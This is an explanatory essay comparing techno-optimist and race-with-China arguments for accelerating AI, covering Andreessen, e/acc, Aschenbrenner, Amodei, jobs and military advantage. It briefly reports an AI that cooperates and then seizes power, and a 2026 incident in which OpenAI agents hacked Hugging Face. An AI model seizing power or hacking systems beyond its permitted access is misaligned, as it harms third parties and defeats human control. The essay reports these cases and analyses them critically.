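# Accelerationism in the AI community: the techno-optimist and race-to-win positions compared

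## Who the accelerationists are and how they came to divide

In the debate over artificial intelligence, accelerationism is the view that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it down. Its followers include investors, company heads, engineers and politicians, most visibly in Silicon Valley and Washington, and their reasons differ. Some expect AI to cure diseases, raise living standards and take over unpleasant work, so they count each delay as a loss. Others think advanced AI may well be dangerous but still want the United States to build it quickly, because they expect China to build it first if the United States doesn't.

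Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the optimistic reason for accelerating AI in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Senator Ted Cruz of Texas gave the other reason on his podcast, saying that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots ..." (quoted by Hausenloy, 2025, in the online magazine UnHerd). People who argue as Andreessen does form the techno-optimist camp, and people who argue as Cruz does form the race-to-win camp. Cruz's remark illustrates his camp's reasoning, though it is hardly a theory of AI risk. He allows that the machines may be deadly and cares most about which country they belong to.

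Four terms are central to much of the disagreement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform, which, read literally, includes physical work. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, though some writers reserve the term for a system that outthinks all of humanity combined.

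Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Amadori and colleagues describe several routes to it. In one, a single system cooperates for a while, then suddenly seizes power. In another, AI replaces people across the economy, politics and social life one function at a time, until nobody is able to object. Techno-optimists tend to think loss of control is unlikely, while the race-to-win camp takes it seriously but fears a Chinese superintelligence more.

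### From a critic's word to a manifesto

The word "accelerationism" is older than the AI debate, and it began as a criticism. The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularized it around 2010, in *The Persistence of the Negative*, as a name for an idea he disliked in 1970s French philosophy, that radicals should try to escape capitalism by speeding up its disruptive tendencies instead of resisting them. Most people now associate the position with Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land treats capitalism as a force with its own momentum, which remakes society and may eventually leave human beings behind. He has expressed support for today's AI accelerationists, although they want progress for the good of people and civilization, a concern with little place in his theory. A violent far-right movement that hopes to bring down society through terrorism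 is also called accelerationism, but it has no part in the argument about AI.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) dates from May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", and a few fellow writers announced it online. The movement treats faster technological progress as a moral duty. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains that the name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that came to put much of its effort into the risks of AI. Jezos has admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

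The joke found a wider audience in 2023, while other technologists were calling for caution. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than a thousand people initially signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The New Atlantis presents e/acc as a reaction to this caution. Programmers had once fought the American government for the right to send encryption code abroad, and now people who built AI were asking for restraint. The magazine attributes e/acc's appeal to technologists who did not work on AI to its role as a counterweight to public worry about the technology industry as a whole. Andreessen took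 an interest, as did Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and some of the investors and founders who joined them added "e/acc" to their display names. In an informal Twitter poll, followers split about evenly between left and right.

Andreessen set out the techno-optimist position in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, and in his manifesto, which followed in October and cites Land. Several newspapers read the manifesto as a statement of e/acc views, and supporters and critics of the techno-optimist camp still quote it more readily than any other document.

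### The race with China

The race-to-win camp originated separately, in defense policy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a *New Generation AI Development Plan* to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of falling behind to that year and describes how quickly companies began using them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military.

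The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed wide export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Some of the officials involved knew the literature on AI catastrophe first-hand. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked at the commission and then in the White House. People in the same government offices were therefore already worried about both China and AI itself before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

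After ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival. Countries competing over factories or fighter aircraft can trade places for decades, but a country that loses the race for a decisive strategic advantage may never get another chance. Someone who believes this can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still want to build it quickly. Two 2024 essays brought this argument to a wide readership: *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

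Under President Trump, officials still talked about a race, but several dropped the belief in AGI that had made it urgent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. These officials want speed because of China but do not accept that AI is especially dangerous, so a listener can no longer infer people's views on risk from their talk of winning.

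Transformer's article is critical, charging mainly that AI companies promoted the race in order to win contracts and escape regulation, though it accepts that some advocates are sincere. Transformer's principal funder, Coefficient Giving, makes grants on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic, which the article discloses. The sequence of events does not depend on whether the charge about motives is true.

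### Maps of the factions

Writers classify the sides in this dispute differently. Katie McQue wrote a guide to them for the American broadcaster NPR in September 2026, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and OpenAI had disclosed that swarms of its agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Her guide, which the Texas member station TPR also carried as *The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions* (2026), has a single heading for everyone who wants speed, "Effective accelerationists and the tech right". In her account, effective accelerationists are emphatic optimists who look forward to medical advances, higher productivity and the automation of dangerous work. The tech right also wants speed and dislikes regulation, but is more nationalistic. It champions American dominance and warns that rules could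 let China overtake. McQue names Sacks as a representative of the tech right and counts Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among its other significant players.

McQue's distinction between optimists and nationalists is close to the one between techno-optimists and the race-to-win camp. The large difference is that she does not divide the groups by their attitude to risk. She describes both as minimizing worries about safety, and her guide has no separate category for people who accept the danger and still want America to press on.

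Amadori and colleagues sort experts by what they predict. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose power. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power between states. Their outlooks range from very hopeful to gloomy.

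The race-to-win camp mostly fits the dominance doctrine, which assumes that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues use this assumption to separate the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, so a person who wants to beat China but also fears loss of control fits partly into both. Techno-optimists are even harder to place. The replacement doctrine describes those who expect better medicine and faster growth in a recognizable economy well enough, but it does not describe Verdon, who hopes that AGI will lift civilization to a new level of energy use and spread it through the universe. Amadori and colleagues themselves call the boundaries porous and say that many experts hedge.

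In April 2025, Hausenloy identified three groups influencing the Trump administration: accelerationists, national security hawks and the populist right. The accelerationists were investors such as Andreessen and companies such as Meta and Nvidia. He divided the hawks, rather than the accelerationists, into "Accelerate America" and "Obstruct China" camps. The first camp would remove permit requirements and regulations and, at the extreme, run a government superintelligence project modeled on the Manhattan Project. The second would deny China chips, trained models and know-how. The most radical of them would give up America's own superintelligence in return for an agreement that each side could verify.

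Hausenloy attributes the choice to how much officials fear AI itself. The more they fear it, the more they lean toward obstruction, since beating Beijing is of little use if the United States then loses control of its own systems. He offers this as political analysis, without a survey or vote count to support it. If he is right, the danger that the race-to-win camp concedes weakens its position, because that danger is more a reason to hold China back than to speed America up.

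Other journalists treat accelerationists as a single group. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, from a Spanish technology site, compares AI to a car speeding toward a bend in fog. Accelerationists, in this comparison, think the precipice beyond the bend is made up and that a Chinese car will overtake if the driver slows down. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, from Hong Kong, defines them as believers in technological progress, which they see as inevitable and good for society. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* classifies people by what they want done, with a separate label for those whose position has changed. Such classifications differ widely, for example over where to place Amodei.

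| Map | Basis of the division | People who want speed | Dario Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| McQue's guide, as carried by TPR | Outlook and politics | Effective accelerationists and the tech right | Close to the effective altruists |
| Amadori and colleagues | Predicted outcome | No heading of their own | Quoted for the dominance doctrine |
| Hausenloy | Influence on the Trump administration | Accelerationists, and some of the hawks | Ally of the hawks |
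| The New York Times | Preferred pace | Those racing to speed AI up | "Slow down" |
| The Standard | Attitude to the technology | Accelerationists | Among the "doomers" |

### Who counts as an accelerationist

The most workable way to classify accelerationists is by the reason they give for wanting speed. This test makes Andreessen a techno-optimist, even though he also warns about China. Woodhouse notes in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* that Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. But Andreessen's case begins with the good that AI will do, and he dismisses the fear that it might kill people as a "category error". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is usually grouped with him and clearly does not hold the race-to-win position. Asked on CNN in 2025 whether it matters who gets there first, Huang said that in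 the final analysis he did not think so. Woodhouse attributes Huang's views to his interest in selling chips. That may be fair, but the test relies on stated reasons and cannot establish the motives behind them.

Sacks is harder to classify. He says that the United States will cease to be the world's leading country if it loses the AI race, which is a race-to-win reason, but he derides people who fear catastrophe, as a techno-optimist would. He has also argued for letting Nvidia sell China all but its latest chips. He shares only half of the race-to-win position, because he wants the United States to win the race but doesn't concede the danger.

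Some techno-optimists choose the accelerationist label, putting "e/acc" in their profiles, but the movement's founders dispute the meaning that others attach to it. Bayeslord, another of the pseudonymous founders, has complained of posts claiming that e/acc opposes work on alignment, which he calls valuable "reliability engineering". Critics use the word as an accusation. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) uses it to name the danger, and Hyams sits on the board of a political committee that supports limits on AI. The race-to-win side usually uses other words. Mint's *America versus China* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and Cruz and Sacks likewise talk of China and of winning. "Accelerationist" is an outsider's description of what their policy amounts to, and it can apply whether or not they accept it.

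Amodei is the hardest to classify. He has long held both beliefs that define the race-to-win camp, that powerful AI is dangerous and that China must not lead in it, and he has pressed for export controls for that reason. His company builds some of the most capable models. In September 2026 he published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the most advanced development enough for safety work to keep up. Mint describes the plan as slowing down just enough to stay ahead of Chinese AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in wanting a commanding lead in a technology that, on Amodei's own account, could escape human control. Accelerationists by definition oppose slowing down, so Amodei no longer counts as one, though he still holds the race-to-win camp's two beliefs. Trump, who wants to preserve the same lead over China by going faster,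 called Amodei's proposal a "sick conspiracy" against AI.

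## The techno-optimist case: abundance, cures and the end of work

Techno-optimists want AI to advance quickly because they think a shortage of intelligence has always limited progress. In their view, people live better than their ancestors because they applied intelligence to farming, medicine, energy and much else. AI would make intelligence cheap, bringing cheaper goods, new cures and less drudgery, so they argue that every year of delay leaves some people poor and lets others die. Techno-optimists broadly share this reasoning, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether anybody will still need a job once it has done what they hope.

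### From cheap intelligence to abundance

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen writes that smarter people do better at school and at work, earn more, live longer and get better results as parents. He also credits intelligence with raising humanity's standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and says that without it people would still be scratching out a living in mud huts. He expects AI to improve all these outcomes much further, because it lets everyone add machine intelligence to their own. He calls developing and spreading AI a moral obligation.

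In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) added a theory of growth. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Andreessen argues that only technology is a permanent source of growth, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources run into limits. He wants intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until both are so cheap that physical goods cost no more than pencils. Each fall in price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He thinks the resulting abundance could support 50 billion people on Earth, and more on other planets. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar forecast in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach.

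The e/acc movement had published its own version a year before Andreessen. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources toward whatever helps civilization grow. They base this on the thermodynamic argument that the universe favors life that captures more energy, and they speak of following the "will of the universe". In a Twitter conversation in March 2023, preserved in the transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon, speaking as Beff, said these ideas had pulled him out of the nihilistic thought that nothing matters if the universe will run down anyway.

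In their tenets, Jezos and Bayeslord advise leaving markets alone. They borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, an economy full of different experiments should improve faster than one in which regulators have made companies alike. Regulators also have to rely on simple models of a chaotic system and on information that gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy.

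This is a fair argument for letting companies compete over most products. But a market improves because bad companies fail, just as Fisher's populations improve because less fit members leave fewer descendants. Society can bear the failure of a thousand software firms. If a single failure could harm everyone, as critics of e/acc fear with advanced AI, variety in how carefully companies work is no longer an advantage.

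Andreessen's inference from individuals to civilization also has a gap. Part of the benefit of intelligence to one person may come at another's expense, as when a clever applicant gets a job that somebody else would have got. A society in which everyone became cleverer would therefore gain less than comparisons between individuals suggest. The gain would also depend on the problem, since some problems remain unsolved because nobody has been clever enough, and others because of a lack of money, data, permission or time.

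### How AI could speed up medicine

The moral case for speed rests mostly on medicine, yet Andreessen says little about how the cures would come. He calls today's medicine a stone age compared with what people and machines could do together, and lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death he says AI can fix. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Asked about the end of disease on CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he said it might be within reach in the next decade or so.

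Amodei has explained the mechanism in much more detail, although he has since asked the industry to slow down. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asks readers to imagine an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it could get done.

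Amodei answers with an idea from economics. He proposes thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much additional intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. Hiring more pilots does not help an air force that has run out of planes, just as another genius does not help a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow. In biology the main obstacles are slow experiments, data that is often poor, and the complexity of living things, where it is hard to isolate one process from thousands of others. Clinical trials add years, some of which he considers unnecessary. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence would cure everything within days.

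He also rejects the opposite view, common among biologists, that AI can only analyze the data they give it. The AI he has in mind would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods of measurement. The new methods matter most to his argument. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene editor CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks they could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

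Amodei gives several reasons for the tenfold figure. A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and cheap, so money was probably not the main constraint. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many teams, or many copies of an AI, could pursue them at the same time.

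Dario Amodei predicts a tenfold speedup, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", as quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a post on the blog manton.org. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists what he expects from it, including ways to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. He is cautious mainly about timing. Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes him as open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of a hundred years in one.

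The reasoning is plausible, and easier to check than a promise to end death. However, its evidence comes from discoveries that succeeded, and nobody has a matching list of ideas that looked equally good but failed in the laboratory. Some scientists may also succeed repeatedly partly because their first success attracted money and students. Even if discoveries came ten times as fast, a study that follows patients for ten years would still take ten years, unless researchers found a reliable way to get the results sooner. Amodei calls his predictions guesses about a world in which "everything goes right", and his timeline starts only once the kind of AI he describes exists.

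Andreessen expects AI to produce cures, so he counts a death as "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but somebody stopped that AI from being built. By the same reasoning, people who release a dangerous system early are responsible for the deaths it causes. He can avoid this conclusion only by showing that AI is not dangerous.

Amodei shares these hopes but prefers to work on the risks, because he thinks market forces will deliver AI and many of its benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do now. A techno-optimist can reply that a cure that is certain to come may still come too late for someone who is ill today. That is true, so it matters how long any delay would last and how much it would improve safety.

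### Is AI dangerous?

Techno-optimists respond differently to the claim that AI could be catastrophic. Some think the danger is imaginary, some think it is real but that better technology will solve it, and a few would accept machines eventually replacing humans.

In the a16z essay, Andreessen argues that there is no real danger of AI causing human extinction. He says animals want things because billions of years of evolution trained them to fight for survival. AI, in his view, is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it will no more want to kill them than a toaster will. He also asks those who predict catastrophe what observation would prove them wrong, and says they mostly have no answer.

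The demand for a testable prediction is reasonable, but much of his case concerns his opponents' motives. He borrows the economists' distinction between "Baptists", the sincere reformers who supported Prohibition, and "bootleggers", who profited from it, and warns that AI companies will use sincere fears to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. He compares the worriers to an apocalyptic cult and points out that some are paid to worry. His firm invests in AI, so readers could suspect his motives too, and he concedes in the essay that people's motives don't determine whether they are right.

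The toaster comparison also misses what most of these critics fear. A system can cause harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, without being alive or hating anyone. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, even though they were mathematics and code that OpenAI had built and owned. The incident undermines Andreessen's assumption that people control whatever they build and own, though it is not evidence that AI will try to exterminate anyone.

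He is much less dismissive of misuse. He writes that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and his remedy is more AI, used to protect computer networks and guard against disease, along with police enforcement of existing laws against hacking and bioweapons. He would counter fake videos by having people cryptographically sign real ones. Bayeslord's defense of alignment as useful engineering reflects the same view of safety as something to build. This approach works best where defenders can move as fast as attackers. Software companies can send out a security fix in hours, but a vaccine against a new virus still has to be manufactured and administered.

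Some of the e/acc founders go further than Andreessen. Jezos and Bayeslord write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they do not insist that intelligent life be made of living tissue. They say consciousness will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars, and they compare people who resist this to a species trying to prevent its own evolution. They are not worried that unconscious machines will inherit the universe, because they expect conscious ones to win the competition for resources.

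They offer no evidence for that expectation, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence, since nobody knows whether consciousness helps a machine compete. Even if they are right, consciousness could survive without any of the people now alive. Human minds moving into machines would be very different from humans dying out while machines carried on, but the tenets contain no rule that would permit the first and forbid the second. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon on his podcast, gives a gentler account of e/acc, presenting it as an answer to gloomy stories about technology and a hope of cultural renewal in the West. Andreessen lists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, but insists there that technology and markets are "pro-human" and that the machines work for people.

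Andreessen warns about China at the end of his first essay, after dismissing most other fears about AI. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to use the technology to control its population and to spread the same methods abroad. He proposes the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, which was to win. Fortune (2023) reported that he returned to the subject on a podcast in July 2023, weighing the chance of a paradise without labor against that of an authoritarian world. Andreessen can consistently hold both the techno-optimist and the race-to-win reasons for speed because he fears China's use of AI rather than AI itself. His call to win is harder to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, so that only a totalitarian world government could stop its spread. If that is so, it is unclear how the United States could keep a lasting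 lead.

### Would people stop working?

The boldest promise associated with the camp is that people will no longer need to work. Elon Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and that people would do it for pleasure, as some now grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. Andreessen rejects the idea. He writes in his manifesto that job growth can continue forever, and that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would turn people into "zoo animals". His firm hasn't changed its position. It re-released Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a conversation about the manifesto, on January 1, 2026. That May, George (2026), a partner at the firm, wrote in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* that AI is "not the end of work".

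Andreessen and George both argue against the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. When a machine makes production cheaper, prices fall. Customers spend what they save on other things, and companies hire people to make them. Workers who use the machines produce more, so employers have to pay them more or lose them to a rival.

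History mostly supports this. George notes that roughly a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent did by 2017, while farm output almost tripled and later generations found work in factories, offices and hospitals. By his count, spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the country gained about a million and a half financial analysts. Travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, and their average pay has risen from 87 to 99 percent of the general average. George attributes that rise to higher productivity, though the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents were the ones who left.

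In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would be rich enough to work 15 hours a week. That deadline is a few years away, and employees on private American payrolls still average about 34 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. George says this is because human wants kept growing, and people found new things to do and buy. Downes, an education writer who answered George's essay, says wealth grew but its owners did not share it widely, so nobody could live on 15 hours' pay.

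Both explanations could be true of different people. A surgeon may work long hours because she wants a larger house, while a cleaner does so to pay the rent. In either case, Keynes's failed prediction gives little comfort about AI. He misjudged how much people would choose or need to work when employers wanted them. Farmhands could move into offices because tractors couldn't do office work, but his error doesn't show what would happen if a machine could also do the new jobs.

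In the a16z essay, Andreessen considers what would happen if machines replaced all existing labor. He says prices would fall to almost nothing, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to meet it. If AI then took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. He doesn't explain why the entrepreneurs would keep hiring people. The manifesto gives a reason, the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI system is better than any person at both law and bookkeeping, but earns more from law. Its owner will use it for law and pay a person to keep the books, because each hour it spent on bookkeeping would lose the owner an hour of legal fees.

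This holds only while machine time is scarce. If another copy of the system costs a dollar an hour, the owner will run a second copy, and a human bookkeeper would have to do the same work for less than a dollar. Comparative advantage implies that people could find some work, but not that they could live on the pay. The techno-optimists' promise of nearly free intelligence is therefore in tension with their promise of plentiful, well-paid jobs. Andreessen's best answer is that a tiny wage would buy a great deal if everything were nearly free, but that depends on which things become cheap.

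So far, the employment figures support George's position. Fortune (2026) summarized the studies a16z cites. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, based on four surveys, found that more than 90 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on their employment over the previous three years. The Census Bureau described AI-related changes in employment as modest and split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In April 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found a largely stable labor market. Such surveys ask managers to judge how many people they would have employed without AI, which is hard to know. Still, the studies agree, and mass unemployment would be hard to miss.

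Young workers are the exception. Using payroll records, researchers at Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other workers after ChatGPT's release. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement. George suggests that the ordinary hiring cycle may explain part of the decline. He also reports that entry-level jobs have increased where AI assists workers, and that unemployment among young software engineers has returned to its trend. These are sensible cautions, but the later Stanford figure gives no sign that the gap is closing.

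George's evidence on how companies use AI is weaker. He reports that executives on earnings calls talk about AI helping workers about eight times as often as they talk about it replacing them. A company that plans to cut jobs has good reason to describe its plans as helping workers. Openings for software developers have grown since the start of 2025, but he admits it is too soon to credit AI. He also points to the jobs that data centers have created for electricians and builders, though those jobs depend on how long the construction boom lasts.

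The data are good evidence that AI had not caused general unemployment by mid-2026. We can't infer from them what would happen if AI could do most jobs as well as people can, as Musk expects and the definition of AGI requires. Anyone who cites them against the "job apocalypse" should also acknowledge that they show no movement toward the life of leisure Musk predicts.

### Who would own the machines?

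If work became unnecessary, people who live on wages would need some other income, and the profits would go first to the AI's owners. Mother Jones' *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* put this objection to Andreessen years before ChatGPT. Kevin Drum, who wrote the article, expected robots to take most jobs and everyone without money to live on "whatever crumbs the owners of capital allow us". The article pointed out that American productivity had risen much faster than workers' pay over the previous sixty years.

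Andreessen regards this as Marx's mistake. He argues that the owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to everybody, as Tesla did when it moved from an expensive sports car to cheaper models, and that powerful chatbots already cost little or nothing. The manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to society. George argues that even if AI makes a few people extremely rich, they will have to spend the money somewhere, which will create new jobs in services.

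Andreessen is probably right that AI will be cheap to use, since companies compete for customers. But a former bookkeeper with a free chatbot still needs an income to pay for somewhere to live, and Andreessen himself names housing, education and health care as the sectors that have most resisted new technology. He blames government for that. Whatever the cause, a small wage will not go far if these costs stay high, even if software becomes almost free. Nordhaus's estimate covers only the share that inventors keep, not how everyone else divides the rest. George's service jobs exist only if the rich prefer human servants to machines.

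Other techno-optimists accept that the market alone may not spread the gains. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay a similar tax on the value of their land. Every adult citizen would receive an equal payment from the fund. Musk talks of a "universal high income", a more generous version of the basic income that Andreessen rejects.

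A cash payment would keep people fed, but the government in power would decide its size. Altman's plan has the advantage that payments would rise automatically with the value of the companies. Both plans require politicians to tax the richest firms in the world for the benefit of people whose labor those firms no longer need. Jacobin's *Atlas Smug* (2014), an earlier reply to Andreessen, explains why that could be hard. It argues that taxi drivers who protested against Uber wanted leverage to negotiate their wages, not slower technology. Workers have that leverage because their employers lose money when they stop work, and in the world Musk describes they would no longer have it. They would have a better chance of winning shares or a guaranteed income while employers still depend on them.

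## The race-to-win case: a dangerous technology that America should build first

Members of the race-to-win camp care less about who owns advanced AI than about which country controls it. They grant that it is dangerous, and their argument for building it anyway has five steps:

1. Very powerful AI is probably only a few years away.
2. The first country to have it may gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other.
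3. If that country were China, the Communist Party could make its rule permanent and perhaps extend it abroad.
4. A secure American lead would leave time to make the technology safe, which a close race would not.
5. The United States should therefore build it first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner defends all five in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Amodei has argued for most of them since October 2024, though he puts more weight on denying China chips than on America moving fast. Other statements of the position are shorter and more political. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 article in the Washington Post, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead AI or authoritarian governments would, with no third option. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page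 newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

Timing matters a great deal to the argument. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. Amodei's date has slipped only slightly since then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that another year or two of the current trend would probably be enough to reach that level.

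China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the critical period to fall within those years. If it comes twenty years later, most of the urgency disappears, because China could build its own chip industry by then, and researchers could work on safety without anyone needing a lead to give them time.

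### How a gap of months could widen

AI developers improve their models by writing code, running experiments and finding more efficient ways to train. If AI can do this work, a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner. Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought a model might be able to build its successor on its own within one or two years.

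Suppose an American developer is three months ahead of a Chinese one, and both improve at the same rate. The American developer's models then become good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next three months it makes six months of progress at the old rate while the Chinese developer makes three, so its lead grows from three months of progress to six. By then the Chinese developer's models are also good enough to double the speed of its research.

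The Chinese developer is still three months behind, because at its new speed it needs three months to reach the American position, but the gap in ability has grown. If research sped up tenfold, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did at the old rate. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far beyond it.

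For the lead to lengthen in calendar time as well, the leader needs some further advantage. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the competition with China, says that advantage is chips. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and use those methods to get more out of its chips. Theft can shrink the lead. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key methods, or the finished models themselves, and then pull ahead by taking less care. His most urgent demand was therefore to lock down the laboratories.

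The supply of chips also limits how far research can speed up, since new ideas are of little use without the machines to test them. Amadori and colleagues report a reply to this, that AI could design better chips and speed up their production, but somebody would still have to build the factories. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote in January 2025 only that a temporary lead might become a durable one, and no one could claim much more than that. AI that writes most of a company's code has taken over a large part of its research, but choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results may be harder to automate.

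### From better models to military power

Amadori and colleagues write that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could stop every other AI program by threat or attack, and then keep its rivals from ever catching up. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI is useful to armies. Stealth aircraft, for example, were useful to the United States for decades but did not enable it to disarm Russia.

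Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would matter as much as the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years.

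But the coalition had spent those decades manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them. A country with new designs still has to build them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robots until the leader could produce drones by the billion. China, however, would start with many more factories. Amodei himself warned in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if the two countries had equally good AI, China's industrial base and its ability to direct talent and money to military uses could put it ahead. An American lead in software would first have to make up for those advantages.

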